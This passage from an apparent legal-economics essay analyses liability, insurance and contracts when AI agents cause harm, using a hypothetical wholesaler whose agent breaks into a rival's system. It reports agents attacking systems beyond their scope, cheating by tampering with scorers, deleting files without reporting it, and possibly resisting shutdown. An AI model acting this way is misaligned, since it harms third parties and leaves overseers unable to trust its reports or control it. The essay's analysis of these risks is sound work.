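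*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, would close the gap by attributing intention according to how a system functions. A court would ask whether the system's behaviour played the role that intention plays in the particular legal rule. The Hugging Face attack looks like a strong candidate, since it would be strange to call it an accident like mistyping an address. Hundreds of agents worked towards the same target over days, apparently for data that would raise their scores, and some described what they were doing as out of scope.

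This approach has two difficulties in hacking law. First, finding that the agent acted intentionally does not by itself make anyone liable. A court would still need a rule that attributes the agent's intention to the deployer or the developer. Second, the federal Act is also a criminal statute, and courts generally give the same words the same meaning in criminal and civil cases. If "intentionally" covered an intention that no human had, prosecutors could rely on that reading too, and a business could face criminal charges over an agent it had supervised properly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, partly because a broader reading would have made criminals of people who break ordinary computer-use rules. Judges who share that concern may prefer to let Congress fill the gap.

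Ayres and Balkin's test of reasonable conduct avoids the second difficulty and would suit a civil claim for compensation. The test would not make a careless company guilty of criminal hacking, and probably shouldn't.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, needs such theories less because the ban does not usually require proof of intent. The FTC's chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Members of Congress have also proposed bills that would make developers liable without proof of intent to hack.

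For now, the rival's hacking claim depends on what people at the wholesaler knew, and when. Suppose a manager reads the agent's log, sees that it has entered the rival's system, and leaves it running because the prices are useful. The rival then has a much better claim for any damage from that point on, because someone at the wholesaler knew about the access and chose to let it continue. If the manager never opens the log, the rival has no such evidence. The doctrine of wilful blindness would apply to a manager who suspected a break-in and deliberately avoided looking, but not to one who never thought to check. A hacking law that depends on knowledge therefore gives deployers a reason to know less about their agents, unless negligence law makes them liable for that ignorance.

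## How each rule changes what a deployer spends on constraint

A deployer that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to prevent one, but prevention costs money. Somebody has to set narrow permissions, read logs and approve steps, and an agent that keeps stopping for approval saves less work. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of economists' standard model of how liability affects spending on prevention.

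### The accident model

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) divides the parties to an accident into injurers, who create the risk, and victims, who suffer the loss. In its simplest model, only the injurer can reduce the risk. Here the deployer is the injurer, and its spending on constraint is what economists call care.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, puts the choice into symbols. If the deployer spends x on constraint, harm occurs with probability p(x), and the harm costs the victim h. More constraint makes harm less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is

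x + p(x)h

The best level of constraint minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of constraint would reduce the expected harm by one dollar. Some risk usually remains, because removing the last of it would cost more than it saved.

The deployer minimises a different sum. It cares about what it would have to pay, which may be less than h. If the law makes it pay L, it chooses the x that minimises

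x + p(x)L

When L equals h, the deployer's interest matches society's. When L is smaller than h, the deployer tends to spend too little on constraint. L can never exceed the deployer's assets, whatever a court orders.

The model adds up everybody's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A rule can therefore produce the right amount of constraint and still leave an innocent victim with a large loss.

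### Case B in numbers

In case B, the wholesaler's agent breaks into a rival's system and destroys data worth $1,000,000. Suppose a year's use of the agent is worth $100,000 to the wholesaler, before any spending on constraint. With no constraint, the chance of the break-in is 10%. Moderate constraint, such as a list of permitted websites and an automatic stop, costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 2%. Having an employee approve every step costs $70,000 and lowers the chance from 10% to 1%. These figures are invented, and a real deployer would have trouble estimating its own.

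| Constraint | Cost | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Net gain from the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Moderate | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Approval of every step | $70,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

Moderate constraint is best. Approving every step is safer, but the extra $50,000 prevents only $10,000 of expected harm.

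The wholesaler looks at its own costs, which depend on the rule. The costs in the next table include what it spends on constraint and what it expects to pay for harm.

| Rule | No constraint | Moderate | Every step | The deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer exempt (frolic, or a void contract) | $0 | $20,000 | $70,000 | None |
| Strict liability (respondeat superior) | $100,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | Moderate |
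| Negligence, with moderate constraint as the standard | $100,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | Moderate |
| Strict liability, deployer has assets of $100,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 | $71,000 | None |
| Only the developer pays | $0 | $20,000 | $70,000 | None, unless the price or contract requires it |
| Strict liability, victims trace one harm in five | $20,000 | $24,000 | $72,000 | None |
| Strict liability with triple damages | $300,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | Moderate, but it abandons some worthwhile deployments |

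An exempt deployer has no financial reason to protect a rival from its agent, though it would probably take some care because an agent that wrecks a rival's database might also wreck the deployer's. If the exemption depends on how narrowly the deployer wrote the mandate, the cheapest way to qualify is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions.

Voidness has the same effect on contract losses, though it can't affect case B, which involves no contract. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent in case A places the $50,000 order, and that the wholesaler would lose $15,000 by honouring it and reselling the goods. The expected loss is $1,500, so a spending cap that costs $200 to set up is worthwhile. If the order is void, the seller bears the loss and the wholesaler has no reason to spend the $200, but apparent authority can give it a reason by holding it to the order.

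### Careful deployers and too many deployments

Strict liability and negligence both lead the wholesaler to buy moderate constraint. The wholesaler pays for the remaining $20,000 of expected harm under strict liability, but the rival bears it under negligence, because a careful wholesaler owes nothing.

This affects how many agents companies deploy, which economists call the activity level. Suppose another deployment is worth $30,000. With moderate constraint it costs society $40,000, so it should not go ahead. Under negligence, the deployer pays only the $20,000 for constraint, so it deploys the agent and makes $10,000, while society loses $10,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay the full $40,000, so it would not deploy the agent.

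In Shavell's driving example, a careful driver who is liable only for negligence considers only his own benefit when deciding how far to drive, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under the same rule, careful taxi drivers have no liability costs, so fares don't reflect the accidents that happen despite their care, and passengers take too many rides.

The activity level matters more for AI agents than for clerks, because a company can copy an agent in minutes but has to recruit and train a clerk. Fifty moderately constrained agents, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a $1 million break-in, would cause an average of one break-in a year. Under negligence, the company would owe nothing for these break-ins if a court thought the constraint on each agent was reasonable.

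Negligence also requires the court to pick the right standard. If the court wrongly demanded human approval of every step, the wholesaler would still buy moderate constraint and pay for any harm, because that costs it $40,000 and compliance costs $70,000. But if the court wrongly accepted a written policy as enough, the wholesaler would buy nothing beyond the policy. In this example, a standard that is too lenient does more damage than one that is too strict.

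Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to judge the deployer's precautions. But American courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the second requirement is wrong. That requirement would weaken the case for applying strict liability to AI agents as more companies used them, even as the total risk grew. Respondeat superior has no such requirement, which is one attraction of extending it to software.

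The main economic argument against strict liability is that victims can often reduce risk too. If the rival expects full compensation for lost data, it has less reason to keep backups. Courts can address this by reducing or refusing compensation when the victim was careless, but they cannot fully solve the problem of activity levels. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done leads both sides to choose the right level of care and activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible for both at once.

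The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. In case B the rival was only running a business with a computer connected to the internet, and there is little reason to limit that. The wholesaler was deciding whether to release an autonomous program into other people's systems. On this point the model supports strict liability for deployers, with a defence when the victim was careless.

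### Deployers that cannot pay

A wholesaler with only $100,000 cannot pay a $1,000,000 judgment. Without constraint, it faces a 10% chance of losing $100,000, an expected cost of $10,000. Moderate constraint would reduce that to $2,000, but it costs $20,000 and saves only $8,000. Strict liability therefore does little to change what a deployer does if it is "judgment-proof", the legal term for being unable to pay a judgment.

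Shavell gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such injurers may take too little care, and they may also do things they should not do at all. In his second example, an electric company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the company can lose only what it has. Similarly, the poor wholesaler would deploy an unconstrained agent worth just $15,000 a year. It would expect to gain $5,000, while society would lose $85,000.

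Few people can afford a nuclear plant, but a consultant with a credit card can rent the same AI agent as a multinational, and may do as much damage with it. A large company can also put itself in much the same position as the consultant by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

Negligence works slightly better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, moderate constraint lowers the wholesaler's chance of having to pay from 10% to 2%. Under negligence, it lowers that chance to zero, because a careful deployer isn't liable. The wholesaler therefore buys moderate constraint once its assets exceed $200,000 under negligence, but $250,000 under strict liability. Shavell proves a general version of this result.

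That result depends on treating care as effort that doesn't use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, finds that when care costs money, the ranking reverses and strict liability produces more care than negligence. A victim can't collect money already spent on constraint, so constraint is a little cheaper for a deployer that might go bankrupt. In this example the effect is too small to change the order. The threshold under strict liability falls only from $250,000 to $245,000, and the threshold under negligence stays at $200,000.

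The judgment-proof problem is also the usual economic explanation for respondeat superior. If the bakery's driver could pay for every accident, it would matter less whether the driver or the bakery was liable. A driver who expected to pay would demand higher wages, so the bakery would bear the cost anyway. But most drivers can't pay for a serious accident. If only they were liable, the bakery would get its deliveries for less than they cost society.

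Alan Sykes, who developed this argument in 1984, also recognised that moving liability to the employer can make the worker less careful if the employer can't observe the work well enough to reward care or punish carelessness. An AI agent has no assets to lose and doesn't fear liability, so moving the loss to the deployer doesn't make the agent less careful. The case for holding the deployer liable is therefore stronger than the case for holding a human worker's employer liable, provided the deployer can pay.

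In 1988 Sykes applied the same approach to the scope of employment, asking whether the employment relationship had made the wrong more likely. If a bakery's driver robs a shop on a day off and would have done so regardless of the job, holding the bakery liable prevents nothing. An AI agent does nothing until somebody puts it to work, so nearly every wrong it commits passes this test, which leaves very little room for a frolic exemption.

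Governments can require risky businesses to hold minimum assets or liability insurance (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*), although this may keep out some small companies whose activities are worthwhile.

### Harm that victims cannot trace

A rich deployer also escapes liability if the victim never finds out who was responsible. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from inability to pay because earlier writers had often treated the two as the same.

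Suppose the rival has a probability q of tracing the break-in to the wholesaler. Moderate constraint costs $20,000 and reduces expected harm by $80,000, but it reduces what the wholesaler expects to pay in damages by only $80,000 times q. If q is less than one in four, that saving is less than $20,000, so a wholesaler that cares only about money buys no constraint, even under strict liability.

Tracing an AI agent may well be difficult. An agent running on rented servers may leave only the hosting company's address in the victim's records. Some victims, like the Australian government in the Medicare case, don't learn of the breach for months.

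Good logs can raise a deployer's expected costs. Suppose moderate constraint includes detailed records that raise the chance of tracing a break-in from 20% to 60%. The wholesaler then expects to pay $32,000 with constraint, compared with $20,000 if it buys no constraint and keeps poor records. Letting courts draw conclusions against a deployer whose logs are missing would reduce the incentive to keep poor records, but courts could do this only after a victim has identified the deployer.

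The usual remedy is to increase damages when a victim succeeds. If victims trace one harm in three, triple damages bring the deployer's expected payment back up to the full harm. But if they trace every harm, triple damages raise the wholesaler's total cost under moderate constraint to $80,000, double the cost to society. The wholesaler then abandons a deployment worth $60,000, although society would have gained $20,000 from it. The right multiple depends on how often victims trace harm, and nobody knows that figure for AI agents.

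Larger damages also do nothing about the judgment-proof problem. A wholesaler with $100,000 couldn't pay $1 million in damages, so raising them to $3 million doesn't change its behavior.

*Employees' Intentional Torts* (2018) argues that undetected wrongs strengthen the case for punitive damages when an employer was itself negligent, but weaken it when the employer is only vicariously liable. It treats vicarious liability as a partial substitute for punitive damages. In the model, a negligent deployer can avoid liability because the victim can't trace the harm, or can trace it but can't prove carelessness. Vicarious liability solves only the second problem, by removing the need to prove carelessness.

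### When only the developer pays

If only the developer is liable, the deployer spends the same on constraint as it would if it were exempt from liability. The developer can change that through its prices. Suppose it expects to pay $100,000 a year in liability for each customer that doesn't constrain its agent, and $20,000 for each that uses moderate constraint. If it charged the unconstrained customers the $80,000 difference, they would all prefer to spend $20,000 on moderate constraint.

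To do this, the developer has to know what its customers are doing. Shavell analyses the same difficulty for insurers, which can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its staff. A developer that hosts the agent can see which permissions are switched on, but it can't easily tell whether the manager who approves each step reads the requests first. If the developer charges everyone the same price, a careful customer gets no reward.

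Still, the developer can sometimes prevent harm more cheaply. Suppose it could build a website restriction into the product for $200,000 and split the cost among 100 customers at $2,000 each. If the restriction worked as well as the constraint the wholesaler would buy for $20,000, it would cut the total social cost of each deployment from $40,000 to $22,000.

Making only deployers pay for harm could also produce that restriction if they knew enough to pay more for a safer agent. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, restaurants have a reason to keep their kitchens clean even when they aren't liable, provided diners know how risky each restaurant is. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend more. Deployers choosing among AI agents are in the same position as the diners, and until recently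 they had little independent information about which agents were safer.

### Choosing a model as a form of care

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

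*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, which put them at the bottom of the ranking.

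With differences this large, the choice of model could matter as much as anything the deployer does later. Suppose a better model costs the wholesaler an extra $10,000 a year and halves the chance of a break-in. With no other constraint, it cuts the risk from 10% to 5% and saves $50,000 in expected harm. With moderate constraint already in place, it cuts the risk from 2% to 1% and saves $10,000, which only covers the extra cost. A safer model is therefore most valuable to deployers that constrain their agents badly, and they may also be the least likely to look at the rankings.

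A strictly liable deployer would make this calculation on its own. Under negligence, whether a deployer makes it depends largely on whether courts treat the choice of model as part of reasonable care. Under the Restatement, principals are already liable for carelessly selecting a human agent, and a victim could use a public ranking as evidence that the deployer had chosen badly.

The tracker measures how often agents cheat in set scenarios, but it doesn't estimate p(x). It doesn't cover how often agents break into other companies or what the damage would cost, and it doesn't test a model with a particular wholesaler's permissions, instructions and monitoring. Its results are also imprecise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it would be unwise to use the scores alone to choose between models that score similarly.

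Models also rank differently depending on the risk being tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a separate test of whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can misdirect it. A deployer whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably care more about that risk than about cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

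Even the best choice of model leaves some risk. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Written instructions help, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, first with no rule against cheating, then with a simple rule, and finally with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

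Instructions cost almost nothing, so a deployer should write them under any liability rule. The 10% risk in case B is best understood as the risk that remains after the wholesaler has written them.

### How people respond to liability

No published study appears to have measured whether liability makes deployers constrain their AI agents more. The best available evidence comes from older risks and is mixed.

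Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states that had introduced "no-fault" car insurance, which limits the right to sue after an accident. They found that reducing drivers' liability led to more road deaths. An earlier RAND study by David Loughran had found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes even when nobody can sue them, because they could be hurt. A wholesaler whose agent destroys a rival's data is in no physical danger, so liability should affect its behaviour more.

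The judgment-proof problem has better support. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied oil and gas companies in Texas after the state made it harder for them to avoid cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger companies that had better records. This is roughly what the model predicts when companies can no longer ignore part of their liability.

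*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) suggests a further reason why deployers may spend too little on constraint. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it.

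About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the number themselves. About three quarters were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. When they set only a general goal for the machine, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12% to 16% were honest, and most chose a goal that would make the machine report false numbers for them.

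The researchers also gave written instructions to human agents and large language models. The models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The experiment can't show how damages would change people's behaviour, because the stakes were small, no competitor lost anything and nobody could sue. But it does suggest that some deployers keep mandates vague because they prefer not to specify how the agent should reach its goal, since it is easier to tell an agent to "find out what our competitors charge" than to "guess their passwords".

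In the model, this adds to the cost of constraint. Suppose the unconstrained agent's methods turn up prices worth an extra $15,000 a year to the wholesaler. Moderate constraint then costs the wholesaler $35,000, including that lost income. Under full strict liability it still pays for the constraint, but only once victims trace nearly 44% of break-ins, rather than 25%. A rule that excuses a deployer because it never asked for the break-in would let it keep what it gained by giving vague instructions.

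### What works on people but not on software

A liable employer can influence its workers with bonuses for a year without accidents and penalties for recklessness. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that these methods may fail with AI agents.

Kolt considers training an agent to value its own resources so that it would respond to money. Citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off. Bonuses and penalties also address the wrong problem in many cases, because they discourage the disloyalty through which human agents often cause harm, while AI agents often cause harm through incompetence.

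People also have trouble monitoring agents that work much faster than they do. A second AI system can monitor such an agent, but it may share the agent's weaknesses, and a company that trusts it may stop doing its own checks.

METR is more hopeful about routine monitoring, but in five of the incidents it catalogued, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A warning can also come too late, as it would have at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

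These limits change which kinds of constraint are worth paying for. A liable bakery can spend money on selecting, motivating, supervising and equipping its drivers, while a liable wholesaler has to rely mostly on selecting the model, limiting what the model can access and requiring approval before irreversible steps. If those measures are expensive or work badly, liability may lead the wholesaler to deploy fewer agents instead of safer ones. That would still be useful where the agent does more harm than good.

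Kolt also rejects making liability depend on how much control a deployer chose to exercise, because a deployer could then escape liability by exercising less. He would instead consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm includes access to information about the agent, such as safety test results, and the power to change its design or operation.

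In case B, the two considerations may favour charging different companies. A small wholesaler knows what the agent is for and can switch off permissions it doesn't need, but the wholesaler can't pay $1,000,000. A large developer can pay and can retrain the model, but it may not know that a purchasing agent has access to a command line. Charging only the wholesaler leaves the rival mostly uncompensated and produces no constraint. If only the developer is charged, the rival is compensated, but the wholesaler's behaviour changes only if the developer can monitor the wholesaler or build restrictions the wholesaler can't remove.

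## Contracts, insurance and capital: who pays in the end

If a court orders the wholesaler in case B to pay the rival $1,000,000, the wholesaler may not bear all of that loss. It might recover part of the money from the developer or claim on an insurance policy. It might also go bankrupt and leave the rival with an unpaid judgment. Much depends on what arrangements, if any, the companies made before the agent did anything wrong.

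### What the developer's contract leaves with the deployer

Software suppliers usually protect themselves by disclaiming any promise of a particular result and capping damages. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make it the customer's responsibility "to evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes an Anthropic warning about actions its software takes for users: "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended." ConductAtlas reads Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for the consequences.

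With terms like these, the wholesaler would struggle to show that the developer broke a promise. Even if it succeeded, the contract's cap on damages would limit what it recovered. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a March 2026 insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at twelve months' fees. If the wholesaler paid $100,000 a year for its licence, as in Goryachev's example, it could recover at most $100,000 of a $1 million loss and would bear the other $900,000. If it paid $200 a month, it could recover at most $2,400 and would bear $997,600.

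Consumers get much the same formula. ConductAtlas gives Anthropic's consumer cap as twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. (Its pages quote the clause in two different versions, so the exact wording is uncertain.)

A liability cap based on fees does not depend on how much damage the agent can do. This resembles the judgment-proof problem, in which a liable party lacks the money to cover the harm it caused, except that the developer has the money and its customer has agreed not to claim more than the cap.

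The rival has agreed to nothing, so it can still sue the developer for the full $1,000,000 if it has a good claim in product liability or negligence. The two companies then have to divide the cost between themselves. A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from the other wrongdoer, a right called contribution. A contract can override that split with an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses.

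The table uses the earlier example of a Californian jury that puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the wholesaler, assuming that both can pay and that the cap applies to claims for contribution.

| Contract terms | Rival collects from | Wholesaler bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | Either | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer's liability to the wholesaler capped at $100,000 | Wholesaler | $900,000 | $100,000 |
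| The same cap | Developer | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Wholesaler indemnifies the developer | Either | $1,000,000 | $0 |

With a cap, who bears $500,000 of the loss depends on which company the rival collects from. A developer that wants to avoid that risk will ask the wholesaler for an indemnity, but if the wholesaler has only $100,000 in assets, the developer would still pay $900,000. Developers' promises to protect their customers tend to be narrow. In 2023, for example, Microsoft undertook to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, a promise that doesn't cover break-ins.

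Indemnities often apply only when the customer has broken the supplier's rules, and it may be unclear whether a deployer has done so. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid people to use its services "to obtain unauthorized access to any system or information". If the wholesaler's contract had a similar rule, the developer could argue that the wholesaler had broken in, because the agent was its tool, and the wholesaler would reply that it had used the agent to look up prices.

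Courts don't enforce every cap on liability. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a limit in a supplier's standard terms generally has to be reasonable, even between businesses. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. That ruling would rarely help a deployer, because developers don't normally intend their agents to harm anyone.

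Large customers can negotiate. Goryachev reports that they now ask for a "kill switch" that stops an agent within five minutes, or one minute if it handles money. They also want logs of every step and 30 to 60 days' notice before the vendor changes the underlying model. These terms should help a deployer constrain its agent, but they don't change the cap, and even the one-minute switch would have been too slow at PocketOS.

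### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market debut that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The stakes are high because the company designs its agents to keep deep access to customers' systems and to run by themselves for days, as Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) explains.

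Anthropic's prospectus leaves open whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions bind the business that deployed the agent. Free Press Journal adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had asked a week earlier whether an innocent user should answer for a result that nobody foresaw.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the version Anthropic made public in October, as Ortutay reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). SpaceX's took up 38 pages. The length is weak evidence of how likely the harms are, since investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk. But Anthropic specifically warned investors that an agent could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, so it would find it difficult to argue in court later that it couldn't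 have foreseen either. If a claim exceeded what Anthropic's contracts and insurers covered, those investors would bear the rest through the value of their shares.

### What insurance does to constraint

An insured deployer pays a premium instead of the loss. Suppose the wholesaler's policy covers break-ins in full, at the same price whatever precautions it takes. Moderate constraint would cost the wholesaler $20,000 and save it nothing, so it leaves the agent unconstrained, and the chance of a break-in stays at 10%. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The insurer has to charge about $100,000 to cover its expected payments, as much as the agent is worth to the wholesaler.

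One remedy is an excess, or deductible, which leaves part of each loss with the policyholder. Moderate constraint cuts the chance of a break-in by eight percentage points, so it saves the policyholder more than it costs only if the excess is above $250,000. Many small firms couldn't afford an excess that large.

The insurer can also base the premium on the deployer's precautions. If it charges $20,000 to a wholesaler with a website list and an automatic stop, and $100,000 to one without them, the wholesaler has the same reason to take care as if it were strictly liable and uninsured. But the insurer has to check that the precautions exist and stay on after the policy starts.

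Policies often deal with that by making precautions a condition of cover. This encourages policyholders to take precautions but can leave victims uncompensated. If an employee disables the automatic stop in March and the agent breaks into the rival's system in April, the insurer may refuse to pay, and a wholesaler with few assets can't pay either.

How the rival frames its claim can also affect whether insurance pays. California forbids insurers to cover losses that the policyholder caused wilfully. If the rival proves that the wholesaler's managers knew about the break-in and let it continue, it may win its hacking claim but lose the insurance money that would have paid the damages. Claims based on negligence or on liability for somebody else's wrong don't raise this problem.

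The rival may have its own cyber insurer, which would probably treat the break-in as an ordinary intrusion. An insurer that pays such a claim normally takes over the victim's right to sue, so it could sue the wholesaler even if the rival didn't want to.

### Exclusions and new policies

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they didn't mention it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG4047, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. A purchasing agent built on a language model fits that definition.

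The exclusion may make little difference in case B, because the standard form does not count electronic data as tangible property and so already does not cover its loss as property damage. The exclusion matters more when an agent causes physical harm, for instance by ordering the wrong chemical for a factory.

Insurers don't have to use the new forms, but their interest seems to be growing. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most of the businesses affected hadn't checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says insurers are adding AI exclusions faster than they are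 adding AI cover. Her company sells insurers the evidence to price AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in this gap, but her account is consistent with the other two.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly avoided adding AI exclusions. Within days of the attack on Hugging Face, experts warned that cyber claims could become more frequent (Snape, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, 2026). A month later, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that companies such as QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies and generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE says it will still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

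Most cyber policies are designed for a conventional security event, such as a thief getting into a server, but an agent can cause a loss without one. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker, and the company itself granted the original access.

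Case A is even less like a cyber claim. The wholesaler's agent placed a $50,000 order using the access it was given, and some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. The Casualty Actuarial Society's article on agents would put a comparable mistake, a binding settlement offer sent to the wrong claimant, under professional liability insurance. A wholesaler that doesn't give professional advice may not have that insurance. It will probably have to absorb the $15,000 loss as an ordinary business expense.

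Besides the wording, insurers have reason to be cautious because they have few past claims to work from. The Casualty Actuarial Society also points out that agents leave thin records and may act differently on different days, which makes it hard even to establish what happened.

Many losses may also occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 wholesalers, each with a 2% annual chance of a $1,000,000 break-in. It collects $20 million in premiums to pay the 20 claims it expects each year. If the break-ins are independent, it will very rarely receive more than 35 claims in a year. But if all 1,000 wholesalers rent the same model and an update makes it reckless, the insurer could face hundreds of claims in a week. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events.

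Specialist policies are filling part of the gap. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for risks such as a model performing worse than promised or producing false information. A wholesaler would need to read such a policy closely before assuming it covers a break-in.

Other companies tie insurance to testing or monitoring of the agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, links its insurance to a safety and security standard called AIUC-1. Auditors test the customer's agents against that standard. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) is about Harbor, which wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk.

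Harbor's approach makes economic sense. Harbor watches the agent all year, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's application form, and it loses money when its own controls fail. But Harbor is small. It raised $10 million, enough to pay for ten break-ins like the one in case B if it spent nothing on anything else, so it will need larger insurers behind it.

### Giving the agent its own assets

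*How to Count AIs* proposes putting the agent in a company of its own, which victims could sue. A human would own this "A-corp", but AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name.

A public registry would record each A-corp's owner, a unique number and the public keys that let others check its digital signatures. The agent in charge could give other agents limited permissions, and the registry could publish those limits so that sellers' software could check them, as with a signed mandate. The law would treat anything done under the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp couldn't blame one of its agents and plead that the act was beyond its powers (ultra vires), because the law would not recognize those agents as separate from it.

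This identifies agents that buy things more reliably than agents that break into computers, because an agent using stolen credentials has no reason to identify itself. The paper therefore proposes requiring agents that take significant actions to register, and requiring businesses that deal with them to check that they have. If the company renting out the server had made that check, the address in the rival's records would lead to the A-corp and then to its owner. Much would depend on whether server companies in other countries also checked.

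The paper's case for this arrangement starts from the limits of suing people. It compares deployers to Walmart after an employee goes on a killing spree. Better hiring or supervision might have prevented the killings, but often only the employee knows what is coming, so the law punishes the employee as well. Even a careful deployer can't see an agent's real goals, and checking every decision would remove the benefit of delegation. The paper argues that making people pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented deters nobody and may seem unfair.

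They expect damages to work better on the agents themselves. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it needs computing power, and an A-corp that loses a lawsuit can buy less of it. Damages can influence an agent that doesn't fear punishment, as long as it includes the cost in its plans, as it would a slow computer or an expensive tool. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But a model that avoids a stated penalty in a simulation could still ignore a distant and uncertain lawsuit when it is halfway through a task. Kolt's warning that an agent with its own resources has its own interests also applies here.

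Even a deployer that can't prevent a break-in can use fewer agents, and strict liability gives it a reason to, so the claim that human liability deters nobody is also too strong. Damages compensate the rival too, which is worth doing even if they deter nobody.

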